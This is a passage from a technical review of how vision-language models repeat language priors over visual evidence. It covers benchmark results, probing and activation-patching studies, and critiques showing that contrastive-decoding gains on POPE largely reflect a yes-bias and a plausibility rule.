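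Ma and colleagues tested 24 models. The table shows the three closed models and two of the six open families. The accuracy figures exclude questions that the model got right without the image.

| Model | Right without the image, of 4,500 | PAR | Accuracy | Average VIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 26.01% | 69.94% | not available |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 28.64% | 68.00% | not available |
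| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 30.44% | 65.87% | not available |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 182 | 51.51% | 42.94% | 4.41 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 156 | 47.17% | 44.64% | 7.13 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 131 | 38.64% | 53.17% | 9.62 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 102 | 30.04% | 63.01% | 10.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 236 | 63.18% | 28.84% | 3.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 198 | 55.35% | 34.51% | 5.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 160 | 42.81% | 48.87% | 8.77 |
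| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 119 | 37.03% | 54.86% | 9.64 |

GPT-5.5 answered 30.06% of the questions wrong and repeated its prior on 26.01%, so about 87% of its errors matched its prior. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, about a third would have matched.

The benchmark has no ordinary version of each scene, so these errors are harder to interpret than those in CounterCount. A model may repeat its prior because it couldn't make out the unusual detail. Adherence to the prior was highest on science and math, at 35.2% for GPT-5.5, compared with about 12% on physical properties.

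The category figures are less reliable than the overall ones. GPT-5.5's six category rates average 19%, well below its overall rate of 26.01%, while InternVL3.5-2B's average almost exactly matches its overall rate. No single set of category sizes seems to explain both results.

### Whether larger models do better

In all six open families that Ma and colleagues tested, PAR falls with nearly every increase in size, which mostly contradicts their conclusion that prior adherence "does not improve with scale". The only exception is a negligible rise from 36.80% to 36.95% between InternVL3's 38- and 78-billion-parameter versions. In their breakdown by category, PAR falls in every category at every step, including between those two versions.

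Even the largest models often repeat their priors, and size matters less than model family. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision had a PAR of 59.54%, about the same as the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's 59.41%.

Vo and colleagues went further, concluding that larger open models are more biased. One of their two comparisons is between two Qwen2.5-VL models, but the larger of these did better on ViSiP-Bench.

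| Models compared | Test | Accuracy | Prior answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 72B | Vo and colleagues | 16.62% → 13.87% | 52.56% → 67.94% |
| Pixtral, 12B and 124B | Vo and colleagues | 12.15% → 13.60% | 58.96% → 72.31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 72B | ViSiP-Bench | 34.51% → 54.86% | 55.35% → 37.03% |
| InternVL3.5, 8B and 38B | ViSiP-Bench | 44.64% → 63.01% | 47.17% → 30.04% |
| InternVL3.5, 8B and 38B | PriVE-Bench | 27.5% → 37.5% | 68.6% → 59.7% |
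| Qwen3-VL, 8B and 32B | PriVE-Bench | 31.6% → 40.3% | 66.2% → 58.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12B and 27B | PriVE-Bench | 39.7% → 30.5% | 53.9% → 61.1% |

In the first two rows, accuracy changed by less than three points. Most of the additional prior answers replaced other errors, which fell from about 31% to 18% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 29% to 14% for Pixtral. The larger models were about as bad at counting the altered parts as the smaller ones, but they gave the usual number more often when they were wrong. That is weak evidence that size makes a model less responsive to images.

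In CounterCount, accuracy on altered images also rose with model size in every open family except Gemma 3, which is the exception on PriVE-Bench too. In most families, larger models tend to do better when the image contradicts expectation, but they may do no better on very hard counting tasks.

Ma and colleagues also report that as model size increases, more questions have a high VIG, but the share with a low VIG does not fall accordingly and in some model families rises. They take this to mean that a large model either responds strongly to the image or stays close to its prior.

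Another possible explanation is that larger models are more confident. VIG depends on log-odds, which become extreme when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. Going from 1% to 99% gives a VIG of 9.2, while going from 0.01% to 99.99% gives 18.4, even though the answer changes in both cases. On questions where the model keeps its prior, greater confidence could also keep VIG low. Researchers can't use VIG to check the pattern in the closed models, because calculating it requires the models' answer probabilities.

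### Changing the question and keeping the image

A model may also do worse on unusual items because the questions are harder. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tried to control how much a question's wording reveals about its answer. They took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four questions for each. Gemini based three of them on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and wrote the fourth from the image alone.

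All eleven models tested did worst on the fourth kind. The table compares results on it with results on the original questions. Six open models were also tested without images, and the table includes this blind accuracy for three of them.

| Model | Original question | Written from the image alone | Original, blind | Written from the image alone, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 35.9% | not tested | not tested |
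| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 31.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 42.0% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 3.0% |

Singla and colleagues present the low blind accuracy as proof that the questions require the image, and the drop between question types as a sign that models rely on text. The first point is reasonable, but it undermines the second. If Qwen3.5-9B could answer only 8.7% of the original questions from text alone, losing textual cues can hardly explain a 27-point drop. A prior could still help in combination with the image, but greater difficulty is a simpler explanation. Claude rated the original questions 2.50 out of 5 for difficulty and the hardest set 4.07. The hardest set also had many faulty reference answers, and human reviewers corrected 42.8% of them.

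The ranking of models is also doubtful. Qwen3.5-9B has the best reported overall score on the hardest set, ahead of every closed model. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's category scores imply an overall accuracy of about 52%, not the reported 35.9%, which would put it ahead of Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 48%.

The images in this benchmark don't generally contradict expectation, so its results provide little evidence about how often a language prior overrides visual evidence. They are more useful as a warning that rewording a question can change its difficulty.

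### Whether repeated attempts reveal the right answer

One way to look for suppressed visual evidence is to ask a model the same question several times. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tested three open models this way on CDH-Bench, another set of images that defy common sense. Drawing eight answers instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 percentage points. The paper concludes that the models have access to the correct visual evidence but their priors suppress it.

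Guessing could produce the same result, because CDH-Bench uses yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time. A stronger test would compare the gain with the gain when the model is given an irrelevant image instead.

Vo and colleagues found less variation when they ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on their altered objects. The most frequent answer made up 92.79% of the responses. Average accuracy was 17.89%, and at least one of the five answers was right on only 26.55% of the questions. Such consistent errors could mean that the models never extracted the unusual detail, or that they extracted it but the prior overrode it every time. Researchers have to examine the models' internals to tell which.

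## Where visual evidence is lost inside the model

When a model answers that a three-legged chicken has two legs, the vision encoder may have failed to capture the third leg, the language model may have failed to extract it from the encoder's output, or the language model may have extracted it but still favored the usual number. Researchers have experiments that test for each of these failures, and nearly all of them use open models because they require access to a model's internal vectors.

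### What the vision encoder captures

Researchers test an encoder by freezing it and training a probe to recover the answer from its output. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) used this test on simple geometry questions that full models often got wrong, such as whether two circles overlap. Probes showed that the encoders of two small open models captured enough information to solve the tasks. Vo and colleagues likewise report that encoders captured the altered details that full models miscounted.

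*Response Wide Shut?* followed the information further into two older models. On a set of everyday photographs, probes on BLIP-2 scored 98.0% at the encoder, 99.0% at the connector and 57.6% at the language model's output, while the model's written answers scored 38.0%. The corresponding figures for InstructBLIP were 98.0%, 98.6%, 95.0% and 70.0%. The largest drop was therefore inside the language model for BLIP-2, and between the language model's output and the written answer for InstructBLIP.

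Encoders do lose some information. The same study found that they captured little about how objects were arranged, which lowered scores on spatial questions.

A probe that fails to find information is weaker evidence that the encoder lost it than a successful probe is that the encoder captured it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 14 frozen encoders and compared each probe with 1,000 others trained on shuffled answers. A probe that scored no better than those recovered little information. But the probes received an average of the encoder's features, and averaging can hide details that occupy only a small part of an image, so the information may still have been in the features before averaging.

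The language model can also compensate for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three models so that the visual features carried less context. The language models largely recovered the lost performance.

### What the language model reads

*Hidden in plain sight* provides the clearest evidence of loss at the reading stage by comparing models with their own encoders. Fu and colleagues connected four vision encoders to the same language model and tested them on six tasks that need no outside knowledge. One task is to decide which of four lettered dots on a photograph marks the same point as a dot on another photograph.

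To get an answer from the encoder alone, the researchers compared the vectors for the patches under the dots and chose the letter whose dot had the vector most similar to the reference dot's. For depth, they trained a small network to estimate distances using the encoder's output. They then asked the full model the same questions in words, once with the image and once with a blank image. The table shows their results averaged over the four encoders.

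| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the same point in two views | 67.6% | 22.1% | 24.5% |
| Matching similar parts of two objects | 43.5% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 33.4% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Judging which object is closer | 86.2% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Matching art styles | 73.1% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| Finding the different 3D object | 54.3% | 31.9% | 31.0% |

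Adding the image raised the full model's score by at most four points on three of the six tasks and lowered it on two others. The models also favored the same answer letters with and without the image.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurs. The encoder-style matching still worked on vectors from the connector and most layers of the language model, although some scores dropped in the last layer. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly, so the wording of the question was probably not the main problem. Fine-tuning the language model on a task usually helped most, and it also weakened the preference for certain answer letters. On the task of matching points between views, about 49% of the original model's answers would have had to change to a different letter to match the distribution of correct answers. This share was 12% after fine-tuning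 the language model, 36% after fine-tuning the connector, and 50% after fine-tuning the encoder.

The comparison favors the encoder, because the researchers supplied the locations of the dots and a suitable way to compare them. The full model had to find the dots, read their labels and interpret the question. In the main experiment, only the connector had been trained to link images and language, so the large gain from training the language model is unsurprising. However, three widely used models from 2023 and 2024 also did worse than their own encoders, even though their makers had trained the encoders along with the rest of the model.

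*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Models compared things that have names much more accurately than things that don't, even when their internal vectors held enough information for both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. A point halfway along a chair leg has no name, so a model that compares images by turning them into words would struggle to match that point between two images. Such a failure to read the image could happen without a language prior about the answer.

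Visual information may also fade within the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the information needed to divide an image into objects built up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped steeply. Fu and colleagues found less decline on their matching tasks, so how long visual information lasts may depend on its type. A late drop at the image's positions need not hurt the answer if the model has already moved the relevant information to other positions.

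### The layer at which the image begins to affect the answer

At each token position, a language model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. Long and colleagues ran ten models with and without the image and measured the distance between the two vectors at the last position after each layer.

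They divided the questions by whether removing the image changed the answer. In the early layers, the distance was about the same for both groups. It then began to grow faster for the questions whose answers changed, at layers 18 to 20 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 20 to 22 in Gemma-3-4B. The layers where this began were similar across datasets, and in Gemma 3 models of three sizes they were about 60% of the way through the network.

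Two runs that end in different answers must have different vectors by the end, so some divergence was inevitable. The useful finding is how late it came. The researchers chose the exact layer by hand, so the point of divergence is better understood as a region than as a sharp boundary.

To measure how much the image affected each answer, they averaged the distance over the layers from that point, l\*, to the last layer, L:

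total visual integration = (1 / (L − l\* + 1)) × Σ d(z_vis, z_blind)

Here z_vis and z_blind are the vectors with and without the image, and d is the distance between them. On VLind-Bench, one of the earlier conflict tests, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correct answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with only 0.15 for the same average over the earlier layers. Some of the higher correlation is expected, because a model usually has to change the answer it would give without the image to get a conflict item right.

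### Correct perception followed by a wrong answer

Stored knowledge can outweigh visual evidence even when the language model has encoded that evidence. In the blue-banana study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, probes could identify an object's color after a tenth of the layers, and their confidence differed by less than 0.03 between the model's right and wrong answers. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the color encoding was stronger for the right answer only 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

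The researchers found that the gap between the final logits predicts success, but this is less informative because a model normally answers with whichever option has the higher final logit.

They also copied internal vectors from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Copying them at every token position changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the color in the picture to the usual color, and the image positions accounted for most or all of the effect. This shows that the answer depends on the information at the image positions. It doesn't explain why models sometimes answer "yellow" when no vectors are copied, since vectors from a yellow banana would be expected to push the answer toward yellow.

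In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang and colleagues checked a model's perception by asking it about the evidence. One picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, and the model has to complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." Before looking at its answer, the researchers asked five simpler questions:

1. Is soccer being played in the image?
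2. Are the women playing soccer, and are the men playing volleyball?
3. Are the women playing volleyball, and are the men playing soccer?

Researchers compared cases in which the image corrected a model's wrong text-only answer with cases in which the model repeated it. Averaged over four models, accuracy in the repeated cases was about 10 percentage points lower on the first check, 11 lower on the second and 34 lower on the third. Gemma-3-4B passed the third check in only 16.1% of the cases where it repeated its answer. Many of these models had therefore failed to reject the misleading alternative before completing the caption.

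A model that tends to answer "yes" could also produce this pattern, because the right answer is "yes" to every question in the first two checks and "no" to both questions in the third. Cases where a model passed all three checks are better evidence that it perceived correctly and then decided wrongly.

Such cases were uncommon. The researchers measured the strength of the prior by comparing the probability of the model's text-only answer, w₁, with that of the correct word, w₂:

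prior strength = P(w₁) / (P(w₁) + P(w₂))

When a model had passed every check and this score was at least 0.99, it still completed the caption correctly 90% to 96% of the time. With weaker priors, accuracy was two to eight points higher. Some of these comparisons rest on very few errors. The model with the largest drop made one error in 43 cases with weaker priors and ten in 99 when the score was at least 0.99.

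Fang and colleagues then built 500 pairs of captions, 100 for each of five models, to test whether rewording alone could change the final answer. In one pair, a woman holding a mushroom "up to" a girl became a woman holding it "in front of" her. They kept only rewordings that weakened the prior without changing which visual clues the text mentioned or whether the model passed the checks. Weakening the prior could change the completed word. The researchers say the pairs show that such cases exist, not how often they occur, and that other effects of the new wording may have contributed.

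### Removing the parts that carry stored knowledge

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) traced the choice between image and knowledge to individual components. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which work in parallel and bring information from other token positions to the current one. The researchers used activation patching and ablation to find out what the heads do. Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer shifts. Ablation removes a component's contribution, here by setting its output to zero, to see whether the answer depends on it.

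They used 467 pictures of objects in the wrong color, from the dataset that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used. For a blue strawberry, for example, they asked each of five models what color "this strawberry here" is and what color a strawberry is "usually". The models answered the "here" question correctly at least 86% of the time, but the "usually" question only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, because the image often overrode their knowledge and they gave the color in the picture.

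To measure the effect of patching, let Δ be the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue". The source run supplies the copied output, and the target run receives it:

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

Suppose Δ is 4 in the "usually" run and −2 in the "here" run, a difference of 6. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises Δ to −0.5, the restoration score is 1.5 / 6, or 0.25. A score of 1 would mean the patch reproduced the whole difference.

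Patching the residual stream showed that the choice formed mainly over a span of 7 to 16 layers, starting 52% to 76% of the way through the network. Long and colleagues found that the image begins to affect the answer at roughly the same depth.

Lietzow and colleagues then scored every head in both directions and selected the outliers, defined as heads more than two standard deviations out along the main axis of variation. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads qualified, but this is not very informative, because about 4.6% of values in a normal distribution lie that far out. Most of the outliers were "promoting" heads, which push the answer toward that of the source run, and the rest push it away.

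The ablation results are more informative. They cover only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, and they come from removing only the promoting heads, which make up 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads.

| Model | Pictures used | Heads removed | "Usually" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
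| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models usually answered "blue" to both questions. Removing the other outlying heads flipped only 0.5% to 19.2% of "usually" answers, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. In PaliGemma-3B, removing one particular head flipped 58.7% of the answers, while in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing any single head flipped at most 9.4%.

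The pattern also appeared on unusual scenes from another dataset, WHOOPS!, such as a snowplow clearing sand. Across the five models, removing the promoting heads flipped 38.1% to 59.3% of knowledge-based answers and 3.7% to 14.3% of image-based ones. The difference was statistically significant for four of the models, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the image by default and need these heads to answer from knowledge. But the two runs use the same images with different questions, so the heads may just carry out the instruction in the word "usually". Removing them would then make the model treat both questions as being about the picture, and the "here" answers would probably change little. The researchers acknowledge that how models process the two questions may explain part of the asymmetry.

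As a check, Lietzow and colleagues selected heads again, this time by keeping the question the same and comparing runs with ordinary and recolored pictures. Removing the new promoting heads flipped 1.8% to 40.6% of image-based answers. They point out that this is still well below the 68% to 96% of knowledge-based answers that flipped in the main experiment. But in the two Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, removing the new heads flipped more image-based answers than knowledge-based ones (40.6% versus 1.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B). Which type of answer flips more often therefore depends on how the researchers choose the heads.

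### Why the image wins in one test and loses in another

These models relied on the image even when they should have ignored it, which is the opposite of the error models often made in the conflict benchmarks. Model size can't explain the difference, because on ViSiP-Bench the same two Qwen models often repeated the answers they had given without the image.

Differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation. A strawberry's color covers most of the object, while a chicken's extra leg takes up a small part of the picture and the model has to count legs. By Bayes' rule, a prior that strong evidence overrides can still determine the answer when the evidence is weak. A probe's success at detecting the leg doesn't show how strong the evidence is for the language model, because researchers train the probe specifically to detect it.

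Even on questions about color, models sometimes favor an object's usual color over the one in the image. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked ten models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, what color a pictured object was. Depending on the model, the usual color was favored on 4% to 42% of the items, so every model still favored the color in the image most of the time.

The choice of items also limits what the ablation results can explain. Lietzow and colleagues used only the 16% to 45% of pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. If it called the blue strawberry red when asked about the picture, they excluded that item, although conflict benchmarks measure exactly this failure. The results therefore show how models switch between image and knowledge when they can use both, but they are little help in understanding what happens when a model is asked about the image and knowledge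 overrides it.

A better test would ask the same models about both colors and leg counts, using ordinary and altered pictures for each question. Lietzow and colleagues propose this kind of crossed design for their own task. The test would also have to include the items on which a model wrongly gives the usual answer. If removing the knowledge heads changed "two legs" to the correct "three legs", that would be good evidence that stored knowledge had been overriding a correct count. If the model instead gave various wrong numbers, it probably never had a reliable count.

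### Long reasoning and attention to the image

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and several studies have found that they attend less to the image as the text gets longer. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), the share of attention on visual tokens eventually became negligible. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that making the same model reason for longer reduced its attention to the image further. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning models attended less to images than the models they were built from.

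Some decline in the image's share of attention is inevitable as the model writes, because the attention weights at each step add up to 1. If an image takes up 1,000 tokens, the question takes up 100, and every token gets equal weight, the image's share is 91%. After the model has written 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the share is 20%, even though each image token still gets as much weight as any other token. By then, the reasoning may also contain what the model needs from the image, such as "the boy wrote 110".

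Experiments that change the reasoning are more convincing. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* tested showing the image again at regular intervals and inserting prompts such as "I have to look back". Both changes sharply increased attention to the image and improved results. The prompts are better evidence because, unlike repeating the image, they don't add visual tokens that would automatically raise the image's share of attention. But they may also have helped by making the model check its work, so the paper's claim that loss of attention is the "fundamental cause" of the problem is too strong.

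Longer reasoning can also help. *Remember-R1* (2026), which documents the same decline in attention, notes that longer reasoning improves scores on some tests of mathematics, logic and document understanding. Longer reasoning also helped slightly on CounterCount's altered images. A falling share of attention therefore doesn't necessarily make answers about the image worse.

Attention weights are generally poor evidence of whether a model used an image. Liu and colleagues compared models' attention with image regions that people had marked as containing the evidence. Attention in the deeper layers concentrated on these regions even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had perceived the evidence, but attention shows only where a model drew information from, not what the information was. A model could attend to the boy's handwriting without being able to tell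 a 0 from a 4.

Total attention to the image does not predict correct answers any better. Long and colleagues found that its rank correlation with correct answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 0.09 on one conflict test and −0.04 on another, neither distinguishable from zero. For InternVL3-8B, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.07.

Lietzow and colleagues found that a model can also switch its source of information without shifting its attention. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the important heads moved about a fifth of their attention away from the image when the question asked for the usual color. In PaliGemma, they attended to the image almost equally whether or not the question asked for the usual color, yet removing the promoting heads flipped most of the knowledge-based answers.

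## Attempts to repair current models, and where their gains come from

Researchers have tried to weaken language priors in current models by changing how a model picks its answer, training it further, adding examples to the prompt or editing its internal vectors. Many of these repairs raised benchmark scores but, as with VQA-CP, higher scores alone don't show that a model uses the image more.

### Subtracting the answer to a noisy image

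The best-known repair, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), needs no training. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model twice at every step, once on the real image V and once on a copy V′ covered in random noise. They then combine the two logits of each candidate word y:

VCD score = (1 + α) × logit(y | Q, V) − α × logit(y | Q, V′)

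The constant α sets the strength of the subtraction and is usually 1. The noise hides the picture's details, so the second run should mostly reflect the model's priors. When Leng and colleagues added increasing noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the model favored "yellow" and "green".

Suppose the logits with the real image are 2.0 for yellow and 1.5 for black, so the model answers "yellow" with a probability of 62%. With the noisy image, the logits are 2.2 and 0.2. The VCD scores are 2 × 2.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 for yellow and 2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.8 for black, so "black" now has a probability of 73%.

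The subtraction worked here because noise lowered the score for "black" by 1.3 and raised the score for "yellow" by 0.2. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that VCD helps only when noise lowers the right answer's score relative to the wrong answer's. If noise lowers both scores equally, VCD leaves the gap between them unchanged, and if noise lowers the wrong answer's score more, VCD makes the error more likely.

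Subtraction can also promote absurd words that scored very low on the noisy image. VCD therefore has a plausibility rule, which discards every word whose probability with the real image is less than a tenth of the top word's. This rule matters a lot for the method's reported gains.

### POPE and the balance of yes and no

Researchers judged VCD and many later decoding methods largely on POPE, a test introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). Models answer questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. The other half name objects that are not in the image, chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. A question of the last kind, called adversarial, might be about skis in a snowboarding scene.

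Leng and colleagues tested VCD on 27,000 POPE questions. On one set of random-object questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.29% to 87.73%. All of the gain came from questions about objects that were present, which the model recognized 83.28% of the time instead of 72.80%. Its accuracy on absent objects fell from about 94% to 92%. On adversarial questions about the same image collection, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, and a larger share of the model's "yes" answers were wrong.

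Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that VCD simply makes models answer "yes" more often. LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too rarely on most of POPE, so almost any change that makes it do so more often raises its score. They tested this with two sham repairs unrelated to the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives accuracy on questions about photographs from the COCO dataset, with the share of "yes" answers in parentheses.

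| Method, with LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random objects | Common objects | Adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% (39.2%) | 85.8% (40.4%) | 83.6% (42.6%) |
| VCD | 88.6% (46.4%) | 86.2% (48.8%) | 81.9% (53.1%) |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% (40.2%) | 86.2% (41.6%) | 83.7% (44.0%) |
| Close calls changed to "yes" | 89.6% (44.2%) | 87.3% (46.5%) | 83.6% (50.1%) |

Changing the model's narrowly decided "no" answers to "yes" beat visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in every column of the results table. On adversarial questions from the GQA dataset, where the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time, VCD raised that share to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

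When Yin and colleagues looked at the noisy run by itself, the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the random-object questions, compared with 39.2% for the clear pictures. According to the theory behind VCD, noise should make the model report objects that are merely likely to be there. But the model was mostly failing to detect objects, so subtracting the noisy run's scores pushed the answer toward "yes".

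The second part of their criticism concerns the baseline. Leng and colleagues compared VCD with plain sampling, in which a model draws words at random according to their probabilities, whereas greedy decoding always chooses the most probable word. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a model correctly gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The plausibility rule discards "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers "no", and the gain comes from removing the random draw.

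On GQA questions, the rule alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while full VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8. The rule therefore accounts for almost all of the gain on common and adversarial objects, but only a little over half on random ones. A further push toward "yes" probably explains some of the rest. That push cannot explain why a third model, InstructBLIP, gained accuracy in Leng and colleagues' tests on random objects, because its share of "yes" answers fell from about 48% to 45%. The rule may explain that gain.

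### Controls for contrastive decoding

A contrastive method should beat greedy decoding, the plausibility rule alone and a fixed bonus for "yes". Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran such controls on VCD and two related methods in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. Adding the same constant to the "yes" score on all 9,000 questions raised accuracy from 85.49% with greedy decoding to 86.86%, which was higher than all three methods. They chose the constant that scored best on POPE, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that a gain of this size requires no information from the image.

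They also compared VCD's effect on 257 wrong "yes" answers and 3,453 right ones. A useful correction would push the wrong ones toward "no", but VCD pushed 96.5% of them further toward "yes". In random pairs of one wrong and one right "yes", VCD favored the wrong answer less than the right one 52.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The figure for self-introspective decoding (SID), one of the other methods, was 69.1%, so calling all three methods "unrelated to hallucination" is too strong. But SID also pushed most wrong answers toward "yes", though less strongly than the right ones.

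The results were similar for written descriptions, which don't involve yes-or-no answers. With sampling, 57.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. VCD reduced this to 57.2% and greedy decoding to 50.0%. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's subtraction with random numbers of similar size but kept its plausibility rule, the figure was 51.4%.

Chen and colleagues agree that VCD fails but dispute that all contrastive decoding methods do. They compared methods on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about which object is in a picture, using scores taken before the plausibility rule is applied. VCD's subtraction favored the correct object on only 41.6% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. AvisC, which alters the visual tokens instead of adding noise to the picture, favored the correct object on 98.3% and raised accuracy to 83.1%. On POPE,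 AvisC increased correct "yes" answers and reduced false ones, which a fixed bonus for "yes" can't do.

AvisC may improve accuracy simply by making sampling pick the model's first choice more often. If the second run gave every option the same score, AvisC would double the gaps between the original scores. The model's first choice would stay the same, but sampling would select the right object more often wherever it already led. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with sampling, so their results don't rule this out. Doubling the original logits without a second run would show whether AvisC adds anything more.

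Only some later papers make such checks. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports both accuracy and how far the share of "yes" answers is from balanced. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) appeared five months after Yin and colleagues' paper but still uses sampling with the plausibility rule. The way an evaluator extracts "yes" or "no" from a model's output can also distort results, according to *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026).

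Contrastive decoding has other drawbacks. *ClearSight* (2025) notes that the second run makes answering much slower and that the subtraction can make text less coherent. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) found that when the prompt allows a model to decline to answer, the subtraction also removes the effect of that instruction. The model then gives wrong answers to some questions that it would otherwise have rightly declined.

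### Nine versions of one model

POPE tests only whether a model can tell if an object is present. Ma and colleagues compared a wider range of repairs on ViSiP-Bench, their test of rare but real scenes, using Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives the model's accuracy and its prior adherence rate (PAR), which measures how often it repeats a wrong answer it gave without the image. Both measures exclude questions the model got right without the image, which are shown in the last column.

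| Repair | PAR | Accuracy | Right without the image, of 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.67% | 51.29% | 147 |
| Prompt to focus on the image | 40.60% | 53.01% | 147 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.71% | 43.11% | 147 |
| Attention amplification | 42.11% | 52.08% | 147 |
| VCD | 39.15% | 55.48% | 147 |
| PAI | 39.01% | 55.23% | 147 |
| NaPO | 37.09% | 57.34% | 209 |
| MAPS | 35.09% | 59.01% | 154 |
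| Post-hoc | 32.05% | 61.94% | 385 |

VCD does better on ViSiP-Bench than its record on POPE would suggest. A push toward "yes" can't explain this, because the questions have four options. But the prior is wrong on every scored question, so a method can gain by steering away from it, much as inverted guessing did on VQA-CP. Steering away at random would be right only a third of the time. VCD lowered PAR by 3.5 points and raised accuracy by 4.2, so on balance the answers that changed became right ones, which is fair evidence that the image guided the changes. ViSiP-Bench lacks an ordinary version of each scene, so it can't measure how often VCD would turn a correct "yellow" into a wrong answer on an ordinary banana.

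Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made adherence worse, but in ReactBench the same kind of prompt usually helped with strangely edited objects, so its effect seems to depend on the task. A good control would give the model its own written reasoning with a different picture. If the answer stayed the same, the model was relying on that reasoning by the time it answered.

Attention amplification increases the weight a language model gives to visual tokens. Doubling the weights of tokens that receive 20% of the attention raises their share to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%, after rescaling. Every visual token gets the same boost, so a chicken's extra leg gains no attention relative to the grass behind it. This may be why the method barely changed the results. PAI amplifies attention and also subtracts the logits of a run without the image. It did about as well as VCD, so the subtraction may account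 for most of its gain. Researchers could test amplification by boosting only the relevant region in one run and an equally large patch of background in another, where only the first boost should help.

### Training away the prior

The three trained models at the bottom of the table have the lowest PARs. NaPO is a form of preference training, which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. In NaPO, the preferred answer fits the image and the rejected one follows the prior. If the preferred answer is usually the surprising one, a model can learn to favor surprising answers without using the image. To prevent this, each question should appear with two images, so that each answer is preferred once and rejected once. NaPO also lowered the model's score on RealWorldQA, a test on everyday photographs, from 71.50 to 66.00.

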